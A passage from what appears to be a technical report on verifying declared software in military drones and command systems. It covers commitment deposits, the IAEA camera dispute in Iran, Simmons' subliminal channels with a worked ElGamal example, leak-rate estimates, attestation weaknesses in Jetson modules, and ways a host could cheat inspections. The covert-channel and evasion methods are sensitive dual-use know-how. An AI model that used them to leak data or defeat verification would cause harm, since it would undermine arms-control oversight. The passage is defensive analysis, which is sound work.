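where *F* is the fingerprint of the software, *r* is a random value of 32 bytes and *H* is the function that makes fingerprints. A chooses a new *r* for each site and each month, so identical software produces deposits that look unrelated. To open a deposit, A reveals *r* and *F*, and B computes *C* again. Without *r*, B would have to try 2^256 values to test a single guess. A can't cheat when it opens the deposit, because finding a different *r* and *F* with the same *C* is as hard as forging a fingerprint.

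A's own equipment has to choose *r*, because a component from B could try values until the first characters of *C* encoded something B wanted to know. A also needs a backup of *r*, because a deposit that A can no longer open looks the same as one that it refuses to open. A should make the deposit on the same day every month, whether or not the software has changed, so that the timing doesn't reveal when it changes.

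### The recordings that stayed in Iran

Deposits leave the records with the host. From 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, depended on Iran's promise to keep such records.

In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra inspections that came with its 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's cameras kept filming, but Iran would hand over the recordings only after the deal was back in force (Masterson 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). The arrangement was to last three months, but the two sides extended it by a month, and it nominally ran out on 24 June.

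On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack damaged a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran took down the four cameras there, and inspectors did not see them until 4 September. One was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two seemed intact, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021), which quotes the agency's confidential report. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, called the unit's disappearance "very strange".

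Eight days after that visit, Iran agreed to let the agency put new memory cards in its cameras, with the old cards to stay in Iran under seal. Grossi called this a stopgap (UN News, *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*). Iran then turned inspectors away from Karaj once in September and twice in October. It said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras (Davenport, 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*). Grossi called the idea absurd, but after UNSCOM a host that raises such a suspicion can expect some people to believe it. To settle the matter, the agency offered to let Iran's security and judiciary officials examine a sample camera with inspectors present, a term of the 15 December agreement (IAEA, 2021).

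The workshop had no cameras for six months, until new ones were installed around the end of December. Iran restarted production there in August, and Masterson cites a newspaper report that it had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. The agency could not confirm where the parts went. Grossi warned in September that the agency could not recover "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for everything a site has produced.

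The older recordings stayed inaccessible because Iran and the other parties never met the condition for their release. In June 2022, after the agency's board censured it, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The 2015 deal did not come back into force, and in September 2025 the UN sanctions it had lifted returned. In a July 2026 letter, Warren refers to an American war in Iran.

Iran's promise depended on a political event that might never happen, so A and B should instead agree on a fixed date when A's records become available. Monthly deposits would have exposed any later editing of the two intact cameras' recordings, but nothing could have replaced the missing unit's recordings, because it held the only copy. Ninety days of A's records take up 225 kB, far less than video, so A can keep copies in several buildings, or give B an encrypted copy and keep the key. An explosion at one site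 would then not destroy the only copy. A could still refuse to release the key, but it would have to refuse openly.

### Disks that leave after review

When A hands over the records themselves, B can examine them at home for as long as it likes. The danger for A is that a disk contains more than its label suggests: deleted files, file names, editing dates and any amount of unused space. The safest procedure never copies a file from the planning system directly:

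1. On the agreed day, A's operator types in B's latest challenge, and the planning system adds a new record to the stored ones.
2. The records go to a release computer, which has no network connection. It reads each one, checks its signature and rejects anything that has the wrong length or an unexpected field.
3. The release computer writes the accepted records into a new file in a fixed order.
4. A reviewer who wasn't involved in the export repeats the check on a second computer.
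5. A writes the file to a new disk and gives it to B. The disk never comes back.

The review and the journey take perhaps a week, so the newest record is that old when it arrives. A could also print the records instead of using a disk. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, so 90 days of hourly records signed with Ed25519 fit into 77 codes. With the larger ML-DSA signatures, they would need 1,800 codes, which would still fit in a few reams of paper. Unlike a disk, paper from A's own printer has no unused space or built-in processor.

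The reviewers can't black out a sensitive field, because the signature covers the whole record and any change would invalidate it. A therefore has to decide which fields it may want to hide before the device signs the record. If the device signs *H*(*r*, time of last restart) instead of the time itself, A can send out the record and keep the time hidden until B has a specific reason to ask about it.

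Only the challenge should enter the air-gapped system. IBTimes UK cites a warning by Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) hacker, that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently once carried to a classified one without adequate review. If an operator types in the challenge and the program accepts only 64 characters, there is very little room for such code.

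### A link that runs outward only

A one-way link sends the same records without a courier. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at the inner end and a light sensor at the outer end. The outer end has no light source, so an outside attacker can't reach the planning system through the fibre, whatever software runs at that end.

A record passes through three computers. A filter inside the air gap does the release computer's job and checks its length, format and signature. A sender turns the record into light. A receiver outside stores it and forwards it to B. The receiver can't report damaged records, so the sender has to repeat each one. If one transmission in a hundred fails, independently of the others, sending every record three times loses about one record in a million.

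B can have each hourly record within seconds, the freshest evidence any of the four routes provides without a visit. But B can't send a challenge, so it has to rely on the device's clock to know that a record wasn't made earlier than claimed. As with deposits, an operator could type in a new marker every month to limit how far ahead A could prepare records.

No person reviews each of the 2,160 releases, so A has to get the filter right before the link goes into service. Its technicians should also check that the outer box contains no light source and that no second cable, for power or maintenance, connects the two sides. A can make the link safer by sending the records once a day in a block of fixed length, but B would then learn about last night's shutdown in the evening instead of within the hour.

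### Simmons and the missile silos

On the third and fourth routes, A can inspect every visible field of every record and still leak secrets, because a valid signature can contain a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while American officials were working on a verification scheme much like the one A and B need.

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), in 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many silos in a field of 1,000 held Minuteman missiles without revealing which ones. The Soviet Union had to be able to check that the messages from the silos were authentic, and the United States had to be unable to forge them.

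Klaus Schmeh, a writer on the history of codes, retells the plan on ScienceBlogs. Trucks would drive constantly between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummy loads, so that the Soviet Union could never know where the missiles were. Each silo would have a sealed unit with a sensor, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union. A Soviet query to a silo would return "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. If more than 100 silos returned "missile", the United States would have broken its promise. Experts had already approved the design when it reached Simmons. He realised that the Soviet module could encode extra information in the checksum, and ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

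Some of the story is uncertain. It ties the plan to SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, but one of Schmeh's readers objected that the treaty didn't require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX. Schmeh also couldn't work out exactly how the original trick worked. Simmons published his account about 20 years after the event, with drawings based on notes he no longer understood. The NSA accepted that the weakness existed in theory but thought it was easy to prevent. According to Simmons, the United States dropped the plan because of its cost.

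A sender can hide information in a message even if the host decrypts and reads it first. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest form, in which the sender has two secret keys instead of one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text with the public key, so the host sees the text it expected and lets the message through. The receiver can tell which key the sender used, and reads the first as 0 and the second as 1.

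Signatures can hide much more than one bit. Many common schemes, including DSA, ECDSA and Schnorr, use a fresh random number for each signature, as Bitslog's *Deterministic Signatures, Subliminal channels and Hardware wallets* (2014) notes. Simmons showed how to replace that number with a message in the ElGamal scheme, an ancestor of DSA. The steps are easy to follow with tiny numbers:

1. The public values are the prime 23 and the base 5. The signer's private key is 7, and its public key is 5^7 = 17, counting in remainders after division by 23.
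2. To sign the message 10, an honest signer would pick a random number. A rigged one uses the number it wants to smuggle out, say 9.
3. The first half of the signature is 5^9, which leaves the remainder 11.
4. The second half is the number *y* that solves 10 = 7 × 11 + 9*y*, counting in remainders after division by 22. This gives *y* = 17.
5. The host checks that 5^10 equals 17^11 × 11^17. Both sides leave the remainder 9, so the signature is valid.
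6. A receiver who knows the private key 7 can solve the equation in step 4 for the number that the signer used, and gets 9.

To everyone else, 9 looks like any other random choice. Simmons argues that detecting the hidden message, or even its existence, is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

### How much could get out

The threat to A is a signing unit that B has built or rigged. The unit reads the planning system's disk to fingerprint it, so it can also read the plans, and it has plenty of time to pick out what B most wants to know.

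If B doesn't know the unit's private key, the unit can still hide a few bits in a signature by trial and error. The unit and B share a secret code that assigns bits to each signature. The unit signs the same record repeatedly with different random numbers and releases the first signature to which the code assigns the bits it wants to send. Hiding 10 bits takes about 1,000 attempts, or one second on a chip that makes 1,000 signatures a second. The same chip needs 17 minutes for 20 bits and about 50 days for 32. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) proves a similar limit for encryption. The number of bits that a general-purpose method of this kind can hide grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which is roughly the key length.

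The limit no longer applies if B knows the private key, for example because it kept a copy when it made the unit. Each signature can then carry a couple of hundred bits, the figure Simmons gives for the most popular schemes. The table shows what could leave A's headquarters in 90 days. A location takes 32 bits, enough to place a unit anywhere on Earth to within a few hundred metres.

| What leaves in 90 days | Signatures | At 10 bits each | At 200 bits each |
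|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| One signed deposit a month | 3 | 30 bits, less than one location | 600 bits, 18 locations |
| Hourly records, by disk or one-way link | 2,160 | 21,600 bits, 675 locations | 432,000 bits, 13,500 locations |

The monthly deposits can leak 720 times fewer bits to the verifier, but 30 bits can still give one position to within about a kilometre, and a single bit is enough to report that an attack order exists. A can reduce the leak from deposits to zero by keeping the signatures at home as part of the deposited records and handing over only the fingerprint *C*, with an *r* that its own equipment has chosen.

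The disk and the one-way link leak the same amount in total, but the link leaks it sooner. At ten hidden bits an hour, the link reveals a new location every four hours, soon enough to target a headquarters that has just moved. The disk reveals the same locations up to three months late.

Reading the unit's software beforehand doesn't rule out such a trick. Berndt and Liśkiewicz cite two famous faults in OpenSSL, a widely used security program with public source code. Both faults, one of them in a random-number generator, went unnoticed for more than two years, though nobody had tried to hide them.

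### Only one valid signature

*Unique signature schemes* allow exactly one valid signature for each message, so the signer has no choice of signature in which to hide data. Berndt and Liśkiewicz conclude that these schemes resist hidden messages as long as the unit can output only valid signatures. A can enforce that condition with its filter, which checks each signature with the public key and discards any that fail. BLS (Boneh–Lynn–Shacham) is one such scheme. Its signatures can be as short as 48 bytes, so 90 days of hourly records would take up 190 kB, less than with Ed25519.

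Ed25519 signatures are not unique, even though an honest unit gives the same signature for a given message every time. Under the standard rules, the unit computes its "random" number from the private key and the message. But a signature made with a different number would also pass the check, and A can't tell which rule the unit followed without knowing the private key. Asking for the same signature twice proves little, because a rigged unit could store its first answer and repeat it.

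A powerful quantum computer would break BLS, and none of the three quantum-resistant schemes compared earlier for storage produces unique signatures. A could use both kinds of signature. Records leaving the building would carry BLS signatures, and the quantum-resistant signatures would stay on site, covered by a monthly deposit, for B's inspectors to check.

Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-resilient signature schemes*, describe another remedy, a "firewall" between the signer and the outside world. With some schemes, anyone can turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message without knowing the private key. A's firewall could do this to every signature before release, which would scramble anything the unit had hidden there. The new signature proves as much to B as the old one. The method works only if nobody can tamper with the firewall, which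 A owns and has good reason to guard.

A also has to check the rest of the record for hidden data. B wants measurements at random moments, and a rigged unit could choose those moments to leak information. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the second at which a measurement takes place can carry almost 12 bits, more than the trial-and-error method hides in a signature. To prevent this, the unit could compute each moment from its unique signature on the record's number. A couldn't predict the moment, because it wouldn't see that signature until the measurement was over, and both sides could then check that the unit had followed the rule.

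The unit can still leak information to B by skipping measurements. If it skips one record out of 2,160, the position of the gap conveys about 11 bits, and A has to explain the gap.

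## Drones, vehicles and munitions in the field

A's planning system stays in one guarded building, where B's inspectors can find it at every visit. A drone, by contrast, leaves a depot, passes to a unit, flies beyond radio range and may never return. A can produce different evidence at each stage, and much of it depends on the drone's onboard computer.

### The computers in current drones

Most of the public evidence about these computers comes from Russian weapons, because Ukraine takes them apart and publishes what it finds. Its investigators have repeatedly found the Nvidia Jetson, a small commercial module for running AI programs. The V2U attack drone carries a Chinese-made board with a Jetson Orin processor, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*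 reports a Jetson in an upgraded Geran-2, a long-range attack drone, and ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports one in a cruise missile. All three articles rely on Ukrainian military intelligence, which says only that the missile's module may indicate the use of AI.

The Jetson Orin has both functions that attestation needs, measured start-up and a signing module, according to NVIDIA's developer guide *Firmware TPM*. The signing module runs as protected software on the main chip, so builders don't have to add a separate security chip. NVIDIA has extended the life cycle of its commercial Orin modules to early 2032, so drones may carry them for years.

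Neither function protects anything until the builder sets it up. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the builder makes its own keys, connects each module by USB cable and burns a fingerprint of the public key into the chip's fuses, which can't be reset. A last fuse then blocks almost all further changes. The procedure is awkward for a fleet already in service. In *Can BootROM Secure Boot be enabled in the field via OTA*, a question on NVIDIA's forum, a developer who had completed it by cable in a laboratory asked how to do it on deployed devices that couldn't go back to the factory. A should therefore complete the procedure before the first drone leaves the depot.

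The signing key is a bigger problem for B. A Jetson derives this key from its serial number, a random seed and a secret number stored in its fuses. The company that prepares the modules generates all three outside the chip and computes the key in advance so that it can get the key certified. NVIDIA tells that company to discard the secret number afterwards, but B cannot check that it did. Anyone who kept the secret number and the seed could compute the same key and forge evidence. The company may be the drone's manufacturer or the customer that deploys it, so it may be A.

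A Jetson signature may not have a hardware secret behind it. In *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*, a company that sells a version of the signing module tells developers they can simulate it without burning any fuses. B would have to know which certificates belong to modules with burned fuses. The start-up measurements that Nvidia describes also end with the core of the operating system, so they don't cover the targeting program or the model.

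B should therefore use the Jetson only as the computer it measures, and get signatures from a separate unit that generated its key while both sides watched. A large drone or a ground vehicle has room and power for such a unit. The unit is harder to justify on a cheap attack drone, where the Jetson costs only a few hundred dollars.

### From the depot to the hangar

At the depot, A's technicians load the disclosed program, the model and the settings. The first signed start-up report can answer a challenge if B's inspectors are present, and can include B's latest marker if they aren't. A also enters the drone in a register, with the airframe's serial number, the signing unit's public key and the seal numbers.

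When the drone reaches its unit, the new crew starts it and stores a second report. B can later see that the same signing unit measured the same software before and after the journey. Only the seals show that the signing unit is still connected to the computer that flies the drone. Without the seals, A could remove the signing unit and the original computer, keep them running on a workbench, where they would still produce valid records, and fly the drone with a new Jetson.

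Before take-off, the crew loads a mission file with the route, terrain images and perhaps the kinds of target to look for. The file changes on every flight, so B can't have a reference value for it, and A won't reveal tomorrow's route. B has to get its assurance from the program instead. If no mission file or radio message can switch off the approval step, B doesn't need to see them. B should search the disclosed program for any function that loads code or settings in flight, because the start-up fingerprint would miss anything loaded that way.

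The drone stores its scheduled self-measurements during flight. After landing, it makes a new report, and the counter shows whether the drone restarted in between.

| Stage | Evidence A can produce | What B still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Loading at the depot | A signed start-up report that answers a challenge or includes a marker | Whether A changes the software later |
| Issue to a unit | A second report from the same signing unit | Whether the seals are intact, until it inspects them |
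| Flight without a link | Self-measurements stored on board | Anything at all until the drone lands |
| Return | The stored records and a new report | Whether a computer that nobody declared was also on board |
| Loss | Whatever the drone sent before it disappeared | Whether an enemy shot it down or A hid it |
| Detonation | Records at the control station and the drone's last message | What happened after that message |

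Because A's program needs an operator's approval to strike, a drone without a link should not strike. If B could show that such a drone did, it would have proof of a violation without comparing fingerprints.

### Recording who gave the order

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to collect proof that states are complying with a ban on autonomous weapons. Every use of force by a remotely operated weapon would need a human decision, and an international organisation would check the records afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want such a ban. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the scheme with some changes.

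The scheme depends on two recorders, one at the operator's console and one on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call them *glass boxes*, because, unlike a black box, their hardware and software are public. They contain only fingerprints and times, while the host keeps the full records. An attack would go like this:

1. The console records the video and data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be in physical keys that both people must guard and without which the weapon doesn't work.
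2. When the operator gives the order to attack, the glass box at the console takes a fingerprint of the part of the record around that moment and stores it with the time. The pair is called a *use of force identifier*.
3. The weapon fires. Its own glass box detects the shot, independently or from a signal that the weapon provides, and stores the time with a fingerprint of the weapon's data.
4. Immediately afterwards, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores it too.
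5. At periodic inspections, the organisation downloads the contents of both boxes and checks that they work and that the host has installed them properly. Altmann also allows the host to gather the identifiers on a national server for more frequent download.
6. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the full records of some attacks. It computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the stored ones.

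Let *t_C* be the time stored at the console and *t_W* the time of the shot stored on the weapon. The attack passes only if

*t_C* < *t_W*,

because a command can't have caused a shot that came before it. The identifier on the weapon also shows that this weapon was in contact with this console. The organisation can choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. By the time the host hands over a record, the fighting it describes is long past, and a thief who stole the identifiers earlier would have learned nothing useful from them.

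Verification also benefits an honest host. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes a 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Sealed records from a console could have supported the denial.

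The time test depends on accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 1.7 seconds a day, more than the delay between many commands and shots, and the host could also set the console's clock back by a few seconds. Linking the records would remove the need for exact times. The console's box would include the weapon's latest record when computing the order's fingerprint and send that fingerprint with the order. The weapon's box would then include the fingerprint in the record of the shot. Nobody can include a fingerprint before it exists, so the sequence would be fixed even if both clocks were wrong.

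The scheme proves that somebody at a registered console gave a command before the shot. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave it, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge. A could also connect the console to a program that approves every target at once, and film an operator pressing a button for show. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that are too fast for people and for swarms that split into more groups than the operators could control. If ten operators approve 150 strikes in a minute, they have spent an average of at most four seconds on each. B could calculate this from the identifiers alone.

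The scheme doesn't show which software was running. A drone with an undisclosed autonomous mode would leave perfect records as long as A's crews flew it by hand. To cover the software too, the weapon's box could sign this record for each shot:

*W* = (*n*, *t_W*, *U*, *H*(*D*), *F*)

Here *n* is the counter, *U* the console's identifier, *D* the weapon's data and *F* the fingerprint of the software from the last start-up. With an Ed25519 signature, the record takes 184 bytes. B can then check that a person ordered the shot and that the drone had started with a disclosed program. If B reads the code and misses that a program doesn't wait for approval, it might still notice a shot without a command.

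Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, and notes that armed forces already record their remote attacks. That is plausible for large reusable drones. But Kallenborn writes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and registering and inspecting a glass box on each one is not realistic. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how a host could cheat.

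### The reloading argument

Gubrud and Altmann would check attacks afterwards because they think no check beforehand can work. The same aircraft can attack under remote control or on its own, and only the software differs. Kallenborn notes that the difference may be a single setting. Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if a host allowed an inspection and its software passed, the host could load a version with an autonomous attack mode soon after the inspectors left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a host could deliberately obscure it.

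A has already disclosed its program, so the objection about intrusion matters less here. Interpreting the program is still difficult, especially if it includes neural networks. Attestation mainly helps with the problem of reloading.

Suppose A's technicians load an undisclosed program the day after an inspection. At the next start, the signing unit records a fingerprint that isn't on B's list, and the technicians can't hide the change without leaving a gap in the counter or breaking a seal. B can use these records to check every day since its last visit, not just the day of an inspection, provided that A's laboratories haven't defeated the signing unit or the seals.

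B still finds out only when it collects the records. If reloading takes ten minutes per drone, twenty technicians can convert all 200 drones in 100 minutes. A could attack the same night, and the inspection that would have revealed the change might never take place. Altmann is therefore right that nobody can rule out an autonomous mode in advance. Attested start-up and continuous logs show only what has already run, so they can catch a host that trains with undisclosed software in peacetime, but not one that waits until the first day of a war to load it.

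How much this matters depends on whether A could wait that long. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in their autonomous mode, and that a host would struggle to hide such a program. Their argument looked stronger in 2013 than it does now. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes civilian engineers and volunteers experimenting with drones at "garage" level, while the state mass-produces the ones that work. A small workshop with a few unregistered drones is much harder to notice than a test range. A country that is already at war can also test in combat.

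For weapons that could decide a war in its first hours, Gubrud and Altmann call for stronger measures than the glass box, but leave those measures to later negotiation. B could limit its exposure by keeping defences that would hold even if all of A's drones turned out to be autonomous.

### Software that changes every week

The reload is easy to spot only if A's software rarely changes otherwise, and armies at war update their drones constantly. CSIS finds that Russian developers turn one design into an attack drone, a scout or a cargo carrier with small changes to the airframe and new software. It also finds that companies with civilian customers keep retraining their models on new data. If A updates its drones every week, about 13 versions will have run between two inspections 90 days apart. B would have reference values for only the oldest of them, and every later record would look like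 a violation.

A fingerprint doesn't show B which of these changes matter most, because correcting a map and removing an approval step both produce a completely different code. National rules provide little guidance. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a review after model updates but doesn't define which updates are "substantial" enough to need one.

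B could insist on reading each software version before A installs it. If that took two weeks, A's drones would have no defense against a new kind of jamming during that time, and the enemy doing the jamming might be B's ally. A would therefore stop complying at the first emergency.

Depositing the versions avoids the delay:

1. A compiles version 8, takes its fingerprint *F*, and gives B the deposit *H*(*r*, *F*), with a secret random value *r*, before any drone receives the version.
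2. B sends back a dated and signed receipt. It doesn't need to approve anything, so this takes minutes.
3. A installs the version, and the drones' records show *F* from then on.
4. At the next inspection, B lists every fingerprint in the records. For each one, A reveals *r* and shows the source code in a reading room.
5. B compiles the code, checks that it gives *F*, and checks that the receipt is older than the first record with that fingerprint.

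Once A has made the deposit, it can't substitute a harmless program. It could still deposit an autonomous version and use it, but then it would have to show B the code or openly refuse. The weakness is that B may read a bad version as late as three months after A first flew it. B could also tell from the number of deposits how hard A's programmers are working. To hide this, A could hand over one fingerprint a week that covers a fixed number of versions, some of them dummies.

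A could also move the approval step from the main computer to a small separate one that controls the weapon's release and fires only on a command signed with the operator's physical key. The release computer's program might be a few hundred lines long and stay the same for years, so B would need only one reference value for it, even if A retrained the targeting model every night. A bad model might propose the wrong targets, but it couldn't attack one without an operator. B's inspectors would have to trace the wiring to make sure that nothing else could fire the weapon. An attack drone that explodes on impact may have no separate release step, because it attacks by flying into its target, so its release computer has to control the detonator.

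The two remedies work well together. A and B could agree that changes to the release computer need B's consent, while all other changes need only a deposit.

### Weapons that fly once

A reusable drone returns with its records, but the V2U, the Geran-2 and the cruise missile with the Jetson are expendable, and whatever they stored on board is normally lost when they explode.

For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann instead has the weapon send its information to the control station just before the attack, and the station stores the weapon's fingerprint and its own. He adds that the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out. One weakness is that all the evidence is then in one building under A's control, and A could invent the weapon's half. The weapon should therefore sign its record before sending it. At 9,600 bits per second, the 184-byte record takes 0.15 seconds to send,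 which is fast enough for the last moments of a dive. With a quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature it takes 2.1 seconds, during which a drone diving at 40 metres a second covers about 85 metres.

The variant also assumes that the link works until the end, when jamming is often at its worst. Some drones are built to finish an attack without a link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites Russian developers who say that their Tyuvik drone strikes on its own after an operator has chosen the target. The console could record that choice and the picture the operator saw, but nothing would show whether the drone then hit that target or switched to another one. If A's promise allows such attacks, B has to rely on its reading of the software to know what the drone does in the last few seconds.

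That makes the check before use more important. A missile or small attack drone may spend years switched off in a crate, where it can't measure itself, and B can measure it only when somebody starts it. Nobody will start a whole stockpile, but B can learn a lot about the rest by measuring a random sample.

Suppose A has a lot of 3,000 munitions, and 90 of them contain altered software. B draws 100 serial numbers at random and checks those munitions. The chance that the first one is unaltered is 2,910 in 3,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 2,909 in 2,999, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives a chance of about 4.5% that every munition in the sample is unaltered, so B has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered munition. At ten minutes per munition, the check takes two long working days.

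The same sample is much less likely to detect a small number of altered weapons. If A has altered only ten of the 3,000, it finds at least one of them 29% of the time. B may accept that risk for a weapon that does its damage in large salvos, but ten altered cruise missiles may be enough for A to attack a government building.

A must also not have time to react to the draw. Loading clean software takes minutes, so inspectors have to keep the chosen crates in sight until they have checked them. Even then, A could have loaded clean software on the whole lot the week before an announced visit, and it can change the software again the week after. The 95% applies only to the software on the day of the check. Seals on the crates help only until A opens the crates to issue the munitions.

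For weapons stored for a long time, a better option may be to use the one-time fuses to lock each module to a single version of its software. A and B could jointly create a signing key that neither holds in full, sign the approved software with it and burn the fingerprint of the public key into each module's fuses. If B then destroyed its share, nobody could sign another version, and the module would not start anything else. On a Jetson, the fuses protect only the early part of the start-up, so the approved software would have to continue the checks itself, up to the targeting program. A would give up all updates, which might be acceptable for a cruise missile but not for a drone that needs a new version every week. A could still replace the module, but it would have to open the munition's case, and B could check the seals and wiring of the munitions it samples.

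B can also count the munitions in the lot. If there were 3,000 in March and there are 2,350 in June, A should be able to show a console record or loss report for each of the 650 that are gone. A missing record could mean an accident, a theft or an autonomous attack, but B would know which serial numbers to ask about.

### Reading the wreckage

Kallenborn thinks investigators can gather evidence from drones that fall on the battlefield, since armies build cheap drones in huge numbers and expect to lose them. They may recover flight logs, images and video. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. A chip designed for AI is weak evidence of autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone may carry one to hold its aim, but Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence against autonomy. That seems too confident, because simple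 target recognition runs on ordinary processors, and he mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to an experimental AI-controlled drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the attack was not encrypted, so experts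 could examine its stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

All of this evidence comes from one side of the war. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The officials believe that an operator chose the petrol station and the drone then chose its exact aiming point, perhaps a propane tank. A treaty would have to say whether that counts as a human decision.

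A missing antenna is the most convincing sign that a drone operates without human control, but it doesn't help a verifier inspect A's drones, which carry a radio because their operators must approve each strike. The sign is also unreliable within a single type of drone. CSIS reports that intercepted V2U drones lacked the parts needed for operator control, while CUAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components* says that a remote pilot can also fly the V2U. The V2U may exist in several versions.

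Kallenborn also notes that a military drone may encrypt its memory or destroy itself to protect secrets, and that investigators don't have ready-made software references for it, as they do for commercial models. Leaving the Jetson unencrypted may have been a mistake that builders will correct now that the findings are public.

When state A has disclosed its software, a drone captured by state B is unusually good evidence of what A runs, because A didn't choose the drone, couldn't prepare it for inspection, and didn't know when B would get it. If B can read the drone's memory, it can compute the software's fingerprint and compare it with the reference value. The result may convince B, but an outsider has no reason to believe it, because B could have loaded the incriminating software itself.

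A signed record would be more convincing to outsiders. The signing unit should therefore erase its key after a crash, as it does when somebody opens the case, but leave the stored fingerprints and times readable. A should also report each loss at once instead of waiting for the next visit, so that both sides can distrust anything later signed with that key. B could then show the old records to an international body, which could check the signatures against the register of public keys.

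## Periodic inspection: what is checked, how many systems and how often

B can learn a great deal from a captured drone, but it can't count on capturing one, so it schedules inspections. On each visit, B's inspectors collect the signed logs and examine the machines that made them, because even a perfect log doesn't show what software is flying the drone if an undeclared second computer is in control. Suppose A's fleet has grown to 600 drones at ten bases, and B may send inspectors four times a year.

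### The declaration

Before the first visit, A has to list its systems. Under New START, each side used its own technology to mark every missile and heavy bomber with a unique identifier, which it could never change, according to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*. Inspectors read the mark from a place that the host's escort chose. The two governments also shared a database and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Between updates they sent notifications, 1,800 in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One kind gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, to help the other side follow it by satellite (*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*).

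A can give B 600 numbered deposits, one for each drone, with the details hidden behind a random value. Handing over the whole register would show B the exact size and make-up of the fleet and let it recognise any drone. If B draws number 214, A opens that deposit and says where the drone is. B then learns the details of 20 drones instead of 600, and A can't substitute a clean drone, because the deposit fixes the serial number and the key. If inspectors notice a drone that they didn't draw, they can ask A to open its deposit, and a drone without one is a violation whatever software it runs.

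Inspectors can't randomly select drones that A never declared. Baker found that an early system of nuclear inspections, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia got most of their information from their own satellites and other intelligence, even with inspections, and used visits to confirm the data they had exchanged. Satellites help B much less with drones, because a drone fits in a shed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that don't need the host's permission, but these are meant for data centres, which can be detected by their heat and power use. For drones, B would probably learn more from whistleblowers and from customs records of computer modules.

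### The draw and the freeze

Neither side should control which drones are selected. Each can bring three ten-sided dice and roll a number from 000 to 999. They add the two numbers, keep the last three digits and ignore 000 and anything above 600. If either set of dice is fair, the result is random, so neither side has to trust the other's dice. The only information that leaves the room is the list of 20 numbers and what A has opened.

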